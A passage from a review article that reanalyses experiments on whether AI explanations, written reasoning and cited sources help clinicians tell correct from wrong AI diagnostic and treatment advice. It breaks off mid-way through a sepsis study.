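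Nobody knows the best doses for these patients, so Nagendran and colleagues couldn't count how many recommendations were wrong or sort the doctors' departures from them into helpful and harmful ones. They also treated shifts of 50 ml up and 50 ml down as the same. An explanation could have led doctors to follow good doses more closely and bad ones less closely without changing the average shift. This explanation didn't make the AI more persuasive overall, but we don't know whether it helped the doctors judge the AI's advice.

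### Agreement with advice that is always right

Unlike these doses, a diagnosis can be right or wrong, but a study can test whether explanations make clinicians' disagreements more accurate only if some of the predictions are wrong. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) included no wrong predictions in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. They asked 121 American telehealth providers, mostly physicians and physician assistants, to diagnose strep throat, a bacterial infection, from a list of symptoms and a smartphone photograph. The participants judged four patients with the Centor score, a standard rule that adds up signs such as fever and swollen glands, and then four others with predictions from a simulated AI.

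The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three kinds of support for the AI's predictions. Some saw figures on the AI's accuracy. Others saw a bar chart of how much redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue had contributed to each prediction. The rest saw four photographs of other throats, two with the predicted diagnosis and two with the opposite one.

| | Accuracy figures | Contributions | Similar cases |
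|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Recognised strep when present | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Ruled out strep when absent | 77% | 65% | 90% |

The AI was always right, so the first row also shows the clinicians' accuracy, and every disagreement with the AI was a mistake. Only the difference between similar cases and contributions was statistically significant, and nearly all of it came from patients without strep. Photographs of infected throats may have helped clinicians notice which signs the patient's throat lacked. Or they may simply have been more convincing, in which case they would have persuaded clinicians equally well of a wrong prediction. The researchers chose the similar cases by hand, and an automatic search might find less helpful ones.

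The improvement mentioned in the paper's title is relative to the Centor score, which was a weak comparison. The score gave patients who had strep only an 11% to 17% risk of having it, so a clinician who took it at face value would have answered "no strep". Participants who used it recognised only 10% of the infections. The AI instead displayed the word "positive". No group saw the AI's prediction without support, so the experiment can't show that any of the three kinds of support was better than none.

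As with explanation A in the invented example, more agreement helps only when the AI's predictions are correct. All the predictions in the experiment were correct, so the full 13-point rise in agreement counted as improvement. If the AI were right 80% of the time, and similar cases raised agreement by 13 points for both correct and wrong predictions, accuracy on yes-or-no questions would rise by only 0.8 × 13 − 0.2 × 13 = 7.8 points, and clinicians would accept 13 more of every 100 wrong diagnoses.

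### What happens when the advice is wrong

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images in each of five conditions: without AI, with the AI's diagnosis, with its probability for each class, with the tumour's location as well, and with areas of high and low confidence around the tumour added. Accuracy was about 74% both with only the diagnosis and with the probabilities. It was about 7 points lower when the AI also marked the tumour, with or without the confidence areas. Some of the AI's advice was probably wrong, but the study doesn't show how clinicians handled the wrong advice.

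In the trial with brain CT scans, by contrast, annotations on the image improved readers' accuracy. But all the clinicians in the breast cancer study went through the conditions in the same order, so they may have become tired. The AI was right 81% of the time on its own test data, which suggests about two wrong answers in ten images, but Rezaeian and colleagues don't report how many there were in each condition. Clinicians agreed with the AI about as often when they saw only the diagnosis as when they also saw the tumour's location, so if the AI made more mistakes in the later set, their accuracy would have fallen even if the location had no effect on them. The study can't distinguish disagreements that corrected the AI's mistakes from those that replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

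In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a simulated recommendation. The researchers deliberately made four of the recommendations wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease from high blood pressure, for whom guidelines favour other drugs.

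The recommendations were presented in one of four ways, and each clinician saw one wrong recommendation presented in each way. Some recommendations came with no explanation, and others with a placebo, a sentence saying that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The other two kinds of explanation highlighted four features of the patient's history or gave prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. A choice scored 1 if a panel of five experts rated the drug among the best, 0.5 if they rated it fair and 0 if they rated it poor. Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without advice.

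| Explanation | Score after a correct recommendation | Score after a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Nagendran and colleagues cite this experiment as a case in which explanations didn't protect clinicians from poor advice. That is fair, since no explanation brought the score after wrong advice back to the 0.357 that clinicians scored with no advice. There is less support for the stronger claim that listing features makes wrong advice more harmful. Clinicians who got wrong advice with listed features scored 0.262, which is significantly lower than with no advice but not significantly lower than the 0.298 they scored after wrong advice with no explanation. The difference between those last two scores is about as large as its standard error.

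The placebo tests whether the mere presence of an explanation makes people follow advice. If it did, the placebo should have raised scores after correct recommendations and lowered them after wrong ones, but it did neither. After wrong advice, clinicians scored highest when they saw prescribing rules. Fok and Weld would predict this, because a psychiatrist can compare a rule with the recommended drug but has to supply the reasoning when given a list of features. However, the advantage over no explanation is smaller than its standard error, so this is only weak evidence that rules help.

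Clinicians in the experiment also seldom followed the recommendations, so explanations had little room to reduce their reliance on them. Those who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Jacobs and colleagues report scores for correct and wrong recommendations separately, which makes the study more useful than most of the others. But they don't report how often clinicians rejected the wrong drug with each explanation, and a clinician who rejected it had 23 other drugs to choose from, many of them also poor. The scores therefore can't be used to count helpful and harmful departures from the recommendations.

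The glaucoma study comes closest to providing those numbers. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), Gomez, Breininger and colleagues asked 87 optometrists whether patients should see a glaucoma specialist within three months, within three to 12 months, or not at all for now. The right answer depended on whether and when the patient later had surgery. Each optometrist judged five patients alone, then five in each of three AI conditions in random order. In each AI condition, four of the AI's predictions were correct and one was wrong.

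One of the three conditions gave no explanation. Another named the three factors with the largest SHAP values, such as a thin layer of nerve fibres at the back of the eye, but didn't show the values. The third showed a scorecard that started from 470 points and subtracted points for each risk factor. One patient's score fell by 128 to 342, below the threshold of 395 for an urgent referral. The scorecard is the model's own formula, which *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* would class as intrinsic interpretability, while SHAP explains a more complex model afterwards. The researchers chose patients for whom both models made the same prediction, so that only the explanation differed.

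| | No explanation | Top three factors | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Followed the wrong prediction | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| Followed a correct prediction (calculated) | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| Decided rightly after a wrong prediction (calculated) | 7% | 2% | 0% |

Optometrists were right 51% of the time working alone and significantly more often in all three AI conditions, though practice may account for part of the gain because the unaided cases always came first. Accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three AI conditions. The rise from 77% to 92% in agreement with wrong predictions was significant, but the scorecard's 85% didn't differ significantly from either figure.

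The last two rows are calculated from the published averages. For example, with no explanation, optometrists agreed with 72% of all predictions and 77% of the wrong ones, so they agreed with about 71% of the correct ones. Rounding could change the figures in the bottom row by 5 or 6 points, so the differences between them mean little, but all three are clearly low.

Optometrists were therefore at least as likely to follow a wrong prediction as a correct one, with or without an explanation. They also gained little when they did reject a wrong prediction. Without an explanation they rejected 23% of them, but reached the right decision in only about 7%. The wrong predictions were two steps from the truth, such as an urgent referral for a patient who needed none, and most optometrists who disagreed moved only one step. The list of factors removed many of these rejections, but few of them had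 been helpful departures in the first place. (A less urgent referral may still be better for such a patient than an urgent one.)

This result counts against Cinà and colleagues' hope that clinicians can judge a prediction better when its factors have a clear meaning. The optometrists understood the factors and still followed more wrong predictions. Most also preferred having an explanation, with 54% choosing the scorecard, 31% the list of factors and only 2% the AI without an explanation.

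### Too few wrong predictions

Gomez and colleagues advise caution about the glaucoma result because each person saw only one wrong prediction per condition, which gave 87 decisions on wrong predictions in each condition. This was enough to detect a 15-point rise in over-reliance, but a useful benefit could easily have been missed. Researchers would need about 310 independent decisions on wrong predictions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 23% to 33% in the share of wrong predictions that clinicians reject.

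Recruiting more clinicians would solve only part of the problem, because the studies also used few cases. All the wrong predictions in the glaucoma study came from four eyes, and three of them were false alarms. The optometrists tended to overestimate urgency even when they worked alone, so they may have found false alarms unusually easy to accept. Jacobs and colleagues used five patient descriptions. Whether an explanation helps clinicians notice an error depends on what the model got wrong and how the explanation looks in that case. Four or five cases can't represent the hundreds of different errors that a hospital's model will make.

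*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. The first claim is too strong, because the intensive-care doctors moved no further towards the AI's advice with an explanation than without one. The second fits the glaucoma and antidepressant experiments, but neither could rule out a moderate benefit. A better test would use dozens of different wrong predictions from a real model, with the explanations the model produced for them.

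## Experiments with written reasoning and cited sources

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave medical students a set of prescribing questions. One was about a 68-year-old man who had once had a heart attack and needed a drug for his blood fats. The language model GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right choice and fenofibrate 30%. According to its written explanation, statins like atorvastatin should come first because the man's LDL cholesterol was above the target for such a high-risk patient, and fenofibrate works particularly well on very high triglycerides, which he also had, but less well on LDL.

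A student who thinks the triglycerides are the more urgent problem can tell which sentence of this reasoning to reject, whereas a heat map only shows which part of an image mattered.

Written reasons are a weaker record of what the model did than heat maps are, though. A heat map is at least calculated from the numbers inside the network. The model generates a written reason the same way it generates the answer, as a plausible continuation of the text so far, and the reason doesn't have to match whatever produced the diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) acknowledge earlier findings that such explanations can be unfaithful to the model's decision, and that when they are, they do little to help anyone check its reasoning.

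Whether a model writes its reasoning before or after its answer also matters. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out the intermediate steps that lead to its answer, so the steps can influence the answer. Reasons written afterwards can only justify an answer the model has already given. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the explanation also came from a different model. An image classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, explained it. When the classifier mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". That may be an accurate description of the mole, but it played no part in the classifier's decision.

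### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Spitzer and colleagues tested chain-of-thought reasoning on 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. The radiologists all diagnosed the same 20 published cases, each with a few sentences about the patient and at least one CT or MRI image. They typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from options. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three outputs from GPT-4: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

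| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's diagnosis right (for the list, its first entry) | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases in which the accompanying explanation was itself correct and cases in which it was not.)

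Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped the radiologists judge whether the model was right and follow it more selectively.

The bottom row of the table supports this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the short answer. Radiologists rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses with either the reasoning or the short answer, though they accepted more of the correct ones with the reasoning. That would still be better than explanation A in the invented example, which led clinicians to follow more wrong predictions as well as more correct ones. But the model made different mistakes in each format, and the figure for wrong diagnoses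 with reasoning comes from just four cases, or about 100 decisions.

When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it also gave one more correct diagnosis than in the short answers, and three more than it ranked first in the lists. Each extra correct diagnosis can raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 points, so better advice could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point difference from the short answers and all of the 9.7-point difference from the lists.

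Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the odds of a right decision were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the short answer. They also analyzed only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without AI, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. As they point out, this leaves out the cases in which AI support made the most difference, but in those cases the formats differed in whether the diagnosis or explanation was correct, so the excluded cases can't show what the reasoning adds to the same diagnosis. In another analysis, which adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, they describe the reasoning's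 lead over the short answer as significant only at the 10% level.

The radiologists' improvement is only weak evidence that reasoning made their disagreements with the model more accurate. Asking the model for its steps may have produced better diagnoses, which the radiologists then followed. Patients would benefit either way, so a hospital choosing a prompt might not care which explanation is right.

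The published figures also imply an upper limit on how accurate those disagreements were. The model alone diagnosed 16 of 20 cases correctly and outperformed every group of radiologists, so those who saw the reasoning must have averaged fewer than 16. They disagreed with about 1 to 1.5 of the model's 16 correct diagnoses and about 2.8 of its four wrong ones. Since they averaged below 16, they can have corrected at most 1.5 of the wrong diagnoses, so at most about a third of their disagreements were right.

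Spitzer and colleagues suspect that the list of five did badly because five named options look like a complete set and discourage clinicians from thinking of a sixth. Other tools may have the same problem. In four of the seven cases in which the list's first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one wasn't on the list. One of these patients, a 59-year-old woman with tumours in her liver and a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, had a melanoma of the eye. In the other three cases, the correct diagnosis was further down the list, but radiologists mostly stayed with the first.

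The step-by-step answer for the same patient did name melanoma, but one of its steps gave no evidence for that diagnosis. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", the answer noted that surgeons had removed the eye partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis, but it gave no result from the tissue. A radiologist can notice this by checking each step, but may count the step as further evidence if they only skim the headings.

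The "short answer" averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief explanation, so the experiment partly compares long reasoning with short reasoning.

### Written reasons for skin diagnoses

The research on skin images, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, seems to suggest the opposite. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with only the model's prediction. Xu and colleagues' earlier preprint describes two experiments that randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of support: a prediction with a confidence score, a heat map, similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or GPT-4V's written explanation.

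In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about two of them.

| | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
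| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as would happen if the four kinds of support differed only in how persuasive they were. Written explanations still raised average accuracy the most, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right on 10 out of 12 photographs. With the same gains and losses, written explanations would give better average accuracy than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right in more than about 58% of cases.

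Laypeople also paid little attention to the quality of the text. When the AI was right but three dermatologists had rated its explanation as poor, laypeople were 11.7 points more accurate with text than with heat maps. Doctors reading chest X-rays behaved similarly in Kayser and colleagues' experiment.

The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They looked at a photograph, without the patient's age or history, and typed in up to three diagnoses. Unaided, they put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases. AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average: 25.8 points with only the prediction and 17.7 with the written explanation.

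The claim that clinicians did best without an explanation is based on that 8.1-point difference. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better.

The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, and Xu and colleagues also conclude from this that physicians resisted its mistakes. But the physicians' own diagnoses were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. The 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions in total. If they were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, their own diagnosis was right in only about 44, or 11 for each kind of support, which is too few to show whether written explanations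 weaken resistance.

The comparison with 320 medical students has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right, and more students than physicians fit that description. But someone who would have missed the diagnosis anyway also counts as deferential, so a less skilled group will contain more such people even if it trusts the AI no more than a more skilled group does. This could also explain why deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues also report that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

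The physicians clearly rejected or downgraded good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but with its help they put the right diagnosis first in only about 33% and included it among their three diagnoses in about 60%. Many evidently treated the AI's answer as a possibility worth listing. That is a sensible response to uncertain advice, but a simple count of disagreements with the AI doesn't capture it.

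Written explanations may also have helped physicians recognize when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. If this result is replicated, physicians who read such explanations could rely more on their own doubts to decide when they need a second opinion.

### The order of the AI's answer and the clinician's

Half of Xu and colleagues' participants answered before they saw the AI's output. The other half saw the output first, answered, and then reconsidered their answer with the output hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. Physicians' final accuracy was 2 points lower when they saw the output first, with an interval from 9.1 points lower to 5.0 points higher.

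Seeing the AI first raised the proportion of deferential participants in most groups. Because the order was random, differences in skill are a less likely explanation here than in the comparison between students and physicians. Among laypeople, the rise averaged 8.4 percentage points and wasn't statistically significant. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, with written explanations. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by his university department, Columbia DBMI, Xu calls that deference "particularly strong". But the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so the 19-point rise represents three or four people.

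The preprint's abstract also reports worse outcomes for both groups when a wrong prediction came first. This is a good reason to investigate the order of predictions further, though the study had too few physicians to estimate the size of the effect.

### Can both results be right?

The radiologists did better with written reasoning than with a plain answer, and the primary care physicians appeared to do worse, but these results may not conflict. The estimated effect of the reasoning was between 0.3 and 14.2 points for the radiologists and between −20.7 and 4.4 points for the physicians. A true benefit of 2 or 3 points in each experiment would fit both ranges.

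If the difference is real, the model's error rate is unlikely to be the cause, because the model was wrong in 20% of the radiology cases with step-by-step reasoning and in about 21% of the skin cases.

The source of the reasoning may better explain why the results differed. GPT-4's reasoning steps helped it reach a better diagnosis to show the radiologists, whereas GPT-4V explained a skin diagnosis that another model had already made, so its text could only change how physicians felt about the prediction. The baselines also differed, because the physicians' prediction without an explanation came with a confidence score, which already gave them a reason to doubt some answers.

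The radiologists could also check what they read more easily. They were specialists, and they could check a step that mentioned long-standing blindness against the case description. The primary care physicians had to judge by eye whether a rash had the features in the text, on images that they mostly couldn't diagnose. Expertise probably matters here. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists were 2.8 points more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone. No experiment has varied expertise, task and source of reasoning separately, so it's unclear which matters most.

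### How persuasive reasons inflate belief

Khanna and colleagues included enough wrong advice to measure the trade-off between following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 15 prescribing questions with five possible drugs, for a total of 3,855 decisions. GPT-4o's advice was right for 73.4% of the questions in the test bank. The students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without its advice.

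Students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, once before seeing the advice and once after. The researchers paid them according to how much probability they gave the right drug, so honest answers earned the most. Half the students saw an explanation with the advice. We define accuracy as the probability a student gave the right drug after seeing the advice.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
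|---|---|---|
| Model right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Model wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Student first wrong, model right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Student first right, model wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the model was wrong. Because the model was usually right, average accuracy rose by 3.3 points. The last two rows correspond to relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, measured in probabilities instead of final choices. The first rose by about 14 points and the second fell by about 14, as expected if explanations make people follow the model more.

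Khanna and colleagues explain this with a version of Bayes' rule. Let $p$ be the probability that a student first gives the drug the model goes on to recommend, and $\mu$ the model's accuracy, 0.73. If the model's errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, a student who weighs the advice correctly should end with

$$\frac{p\,\mu}{p\,\mu+(1-p)\,\frac{1-\mu}{4}}$$

An explanation adds a persuasiveness weight:

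$$\frac{p\,\mu\,e^{\lambda q}}{p\,\mu\,e^{\lambda q}+(1-p)\,\frac{1-\mu}{4}}$$

Here $q$, between 0 and 1, is how good the explanation seems, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the student responds to good explanations. If $\lambda$ is zero, the weight is 1 and the explanation changes nothing.

A student might be 95% sure that one drug is right and give the recommended drug the other 5%. Weighing the advice correctly should raise the recommended drug to 36%, so the student would keep the original choice. If the explanation doubles the weight the student gives the advice, the recommended drug rises to 53% and the student switches. The explanation has this effect whether the advice is right or wrong.

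The real effect seems to have been smaller. Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate students would have to think the model was to justify their changes of mind. When the model was right, students acted as if it were 83.9% accurate without an explanation and 88.2% accurate with one. When it was wrong, the figures were 75.8% and 79.2%. By a rough calculation from these averages, the explanation multiplied the implied odds that the model was right by about 1.4 when its advice was right and 1.2 when it was wrong. Students already trusted the model too much before they saw any explanation.

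The formula produces indiscriminate trust only if explanations are, on average, equally good for right and wrong advice. Khanna and colleagues argue that they are, because a language model writes its explanation from what it observes, without access to the truth. But this reason isn't sufficient, because an ambiguous case could lead a model both to make more mistakes and to write vaguer explanations. Vagueness would then be a useful sign that the advice may be wrong.

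They also conclude that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong. Their evidence is that explanations increased how far students shifted their opinions more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. But when the model recommends the correct drug, students often favour it already, so they have less room to shift further towards it.

The accuracy figures suggest a milder conclusion. Per 1,000 decisions, they imply these totals:

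| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 733 | 733 |
| Lost by doubting correct advice | 92 | 46 |
| Gained by doubting wrong advice | 38 | 25 |
| Right in total | 679 | 712 |

Explanations halved the students' losses from doubting correct advice and cut their gains from doubting wrong advice by a third. So explanations mostly made the students doubt the model less. The students also seemed slightly better at choosing when to doubt it, but that difference could be chance. Even with explanations, they did worse than they would have by always accepting the advice.

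Half the students saw the model's two leading options with probabilities, and the others saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues expected the probabilities to make students more cautious about wrong advice. When no explanation was shown and the model's first choice was wrong, students who saw probabilities gave the right drug more weight than the others did (18.2% compared with 10.4%). This may be partly because the right drug was sometimes the second option shown. Adding explanations reduced accuracy on wrong advice by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues interpret this as evidence that probabilities make explanations more harmful, but the difference between the two effects is about as large as its standard error.

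Khanna and colleagues recommend showing explanations selectively, for example only when the model is very confident. They estimate from these results that this would be worth more than explaining every prediction, but they didn't test it.

### Answers with cited sources

A cited source could solve part of the problem, because a clinician can read it without relying on the model's account of its own reasoning. CORA, the system that Chanda and colleagues tested on physicians in dermatology, searches its collection for relevant passages. If it judges them insufficient, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to three times in all. It then gives the ten best passages to a language model, Llama-4 Scout, which must answer from them and list the ones it used.

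The 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions and rated whether each cited text supported CORA's answer. Chanda and colleagues hid the sources' names so that a famous textbook wouldn't sway anyone, and highlighted sentences relevant to the question or to any of the possible answers. They told the physicians to rate the support regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. The physicians didn't know that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

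Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across the 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. By subtraction from the published counts, CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases and had given the same right answer as the physician in the other six.

CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, a figure also calculated by subtraction, so the physicians would have done better by accepting all its answers. Their final answers were wrong in 67 decisions where CORA was right, and right in 31 where it was wrong.

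The table covers the 219 decisions in which exactly one side, the physician or CORA, was right at first, and divides them by the ratings of the sources. The last three rows are calculated from the printed counts, on the assumption that physicians who gave up a right answer switched to CORA's.

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
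| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| Departures from CORA's answer | 36 of 144 (25%) | 56 of 75 (75%) |
| Departures that were right | 8 of 36 (22%) | 23 of 56 (41%) |
| Right if physicians had always taken CORA's answer | 121 of 144 (84%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise that when physicians thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept a right answer in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%). They suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and that physicians didn't reliably notice when that fact was missing. Such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

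They also think the physicians' judgement served them well when they found no support, but the counts are less favourable. In those cases physicians rejected CORA's answer three-quarters of the time, and most of these rejections were wrong, because CORA was still right in two-thirds of these disagreements. Physicians made 33 errors by rejecting correct answers and only two by giving up right answers for wrong ones. Missing support justified only somewhat more doubt, but physicians treated it as a good reason to reject the answer.

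Perceived support mostly changed how often physicians followed CORA. When they saw support, they rejected 23% of its correct answers and 35% of its wrong ones, so they were about 1.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one. When they saw no support, they rejected 66% of correct answers and 92% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.4. Physicians therefore told right answers from wrong ones about equally well whether or not they saw support.

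Physicians' ratings of the sources helped predict whether CORA was right. When three physicians rated the same question and most of them found a supportive source, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. This counts against extending Khanna and colleagues' assumption to citations, since the evidence tended to look better when the answer was right. In the 219 disagreements, however, physicians found no support for 29% of CORA's correct answers and 52% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, finding no support lowers the chance that CORA is right from 78% to 67%, which isn't low enough to justify rejecting its answer without some other reason.

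The ratings also partly test for confirmation bias, which would lead physicians to find support equally often for correct and wrong answers that contradicted their own. They found support for 71% of these correct answers and 48% of the wrong ones. But when CORA's correct answer matched their own, they found support about 85% of the time, as calculated from the published percentages. Agreement may have made them more generous, or good sources may have been easier to find for the questions they got right.

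The physicians decided which sources counted as supportive in the table, and the researchers didn't assign support at random. A physician who feels sure of their own answer may both reject CORA's answer and judge its sources harshly. Perceived support could therefore be associated with more switching and less resistance even if the sources had no influence. The samples are also small. The 34.8% comes from 23 decisions and has a confidence interval from 17.2% to 52.6%.

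No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show how much of the 11.8-point gain came from the sources, the answer or a second look at the question. The questions also favoured CORA, because Chanda and colleagues drew them only from the 45% of the full set for which it had classified its passages as sufficient. In ordinary use, it would more often have to answer from weak sources. Participants also had to rate every source before deciding, which most physicians wouldn't do in practice.

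Chanda and colleagues cite earlier research in which citations raised people's stated trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were chosen at random. Those participants weren't experts, and a person can report more trust in an answer without changing a diagnosis. But random citations can't help anyone judge an answer, so increased trust doesn't show that clinicians have become better at rejecting wrong answers.

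## Experiments that change when and how evidence is shown

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually can't make it more accurate, but it may be able to choose how the output appears. For example, it might show one recommendation or several, add a warning, or ask clinicians for their own answer first. In the skin study, participants who saw the AI's answer first seemed to defer to it more, though few of them were physicians. Several experiments have tested whether such choices make people more selective about when they disagree with a model.

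### One recommendation or several options

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of presenting advice about fluids and vasopressors. Their model chooses among 12 treatments, which combine four options for fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or drugs that remove fluid) with three for vasopressors (none, one or several). It finds the 100 most similar cases in past records, groups them by the treatment the patients received, and calculates each group's in-hospital death rate. It then recommends the treatment with the lowest rate. Some groups may be very small. If only eight patients received a treatment, one more death raises its estimated death rate by 12.5 percentage points.

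Sivaraman and colleagues first checked the model against the records of 6,928 patients. On average, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the decisions of the patients' own doctors. This advantage disappeared for patients who had abnormal results in many organ systems or whose plausible treatments differed widely. Doctors most want help with these complex cases, so the experiment used six of them.

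Between 15 October and 4 December 2025, 228 American critical care physicians each chose treatments for four to six of these patients and saw the AI's advice for all but one of them. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The researchers expected the two lists to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible answer without seeing the AI's output, and the treatments with the highest rating for each patient counted as optimal.

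| | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians chose significantly better with a single recommendation than with options to avoid, but no format led to choices significantly different from unaided ones. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference, with odds of an optimal choice 1.69 times as high as without advice (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). The same comparisons were significant when the researchers used the panel's full ratings, the measure they had preregistered.

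Physicians who saw the single recommendation chose an optimal treatment about 25 percentage points more often than the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it. Sivaraman and colleagues emphasize this gap and take it as a sign that the physicians overcame poor advice. But unaided physicians already chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, so about 15 points of the gap reflect the physicians' superiority to the model on these patients. The other nine points could be a benefit of the advice or due to chance.

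Clinicians in the ear and prostate studies would have done better by accepting every prediction, but in this study, following the model more often at random would have made decisions worse. Yet physicians shown the single recommendation chose the recommended treatment much more often than unaided physicians did (26.8% against 8.0%), and their decisions were, if anything, better.

### Choosing a treatment next to the recommended one

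Sivaraman and colleagues explain this with "advice adaptation", in which a physician chooses a treatment next to the recommended one instead of accepting or ignoring the recommendation. The 12 treatments form a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other. Two treatments are neighbours if they differ by a single step in either fluid or vasopressors and match on the other. If the model recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, then up to a litre of fluid with one vasopressor is a neighbour. Choosing it counts as a departure from the advice, but the advice may still have influenced the choice.

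In a secondary analysis, they split the cases by whether following the advice would have produced good or poor decisions. For the single recommendation, the share of physicians who chose a neighbouring treatment changed in opposite directions:

| | Unaided physicians | Physicians who saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Poor advice | 25.5% | 38.8% |

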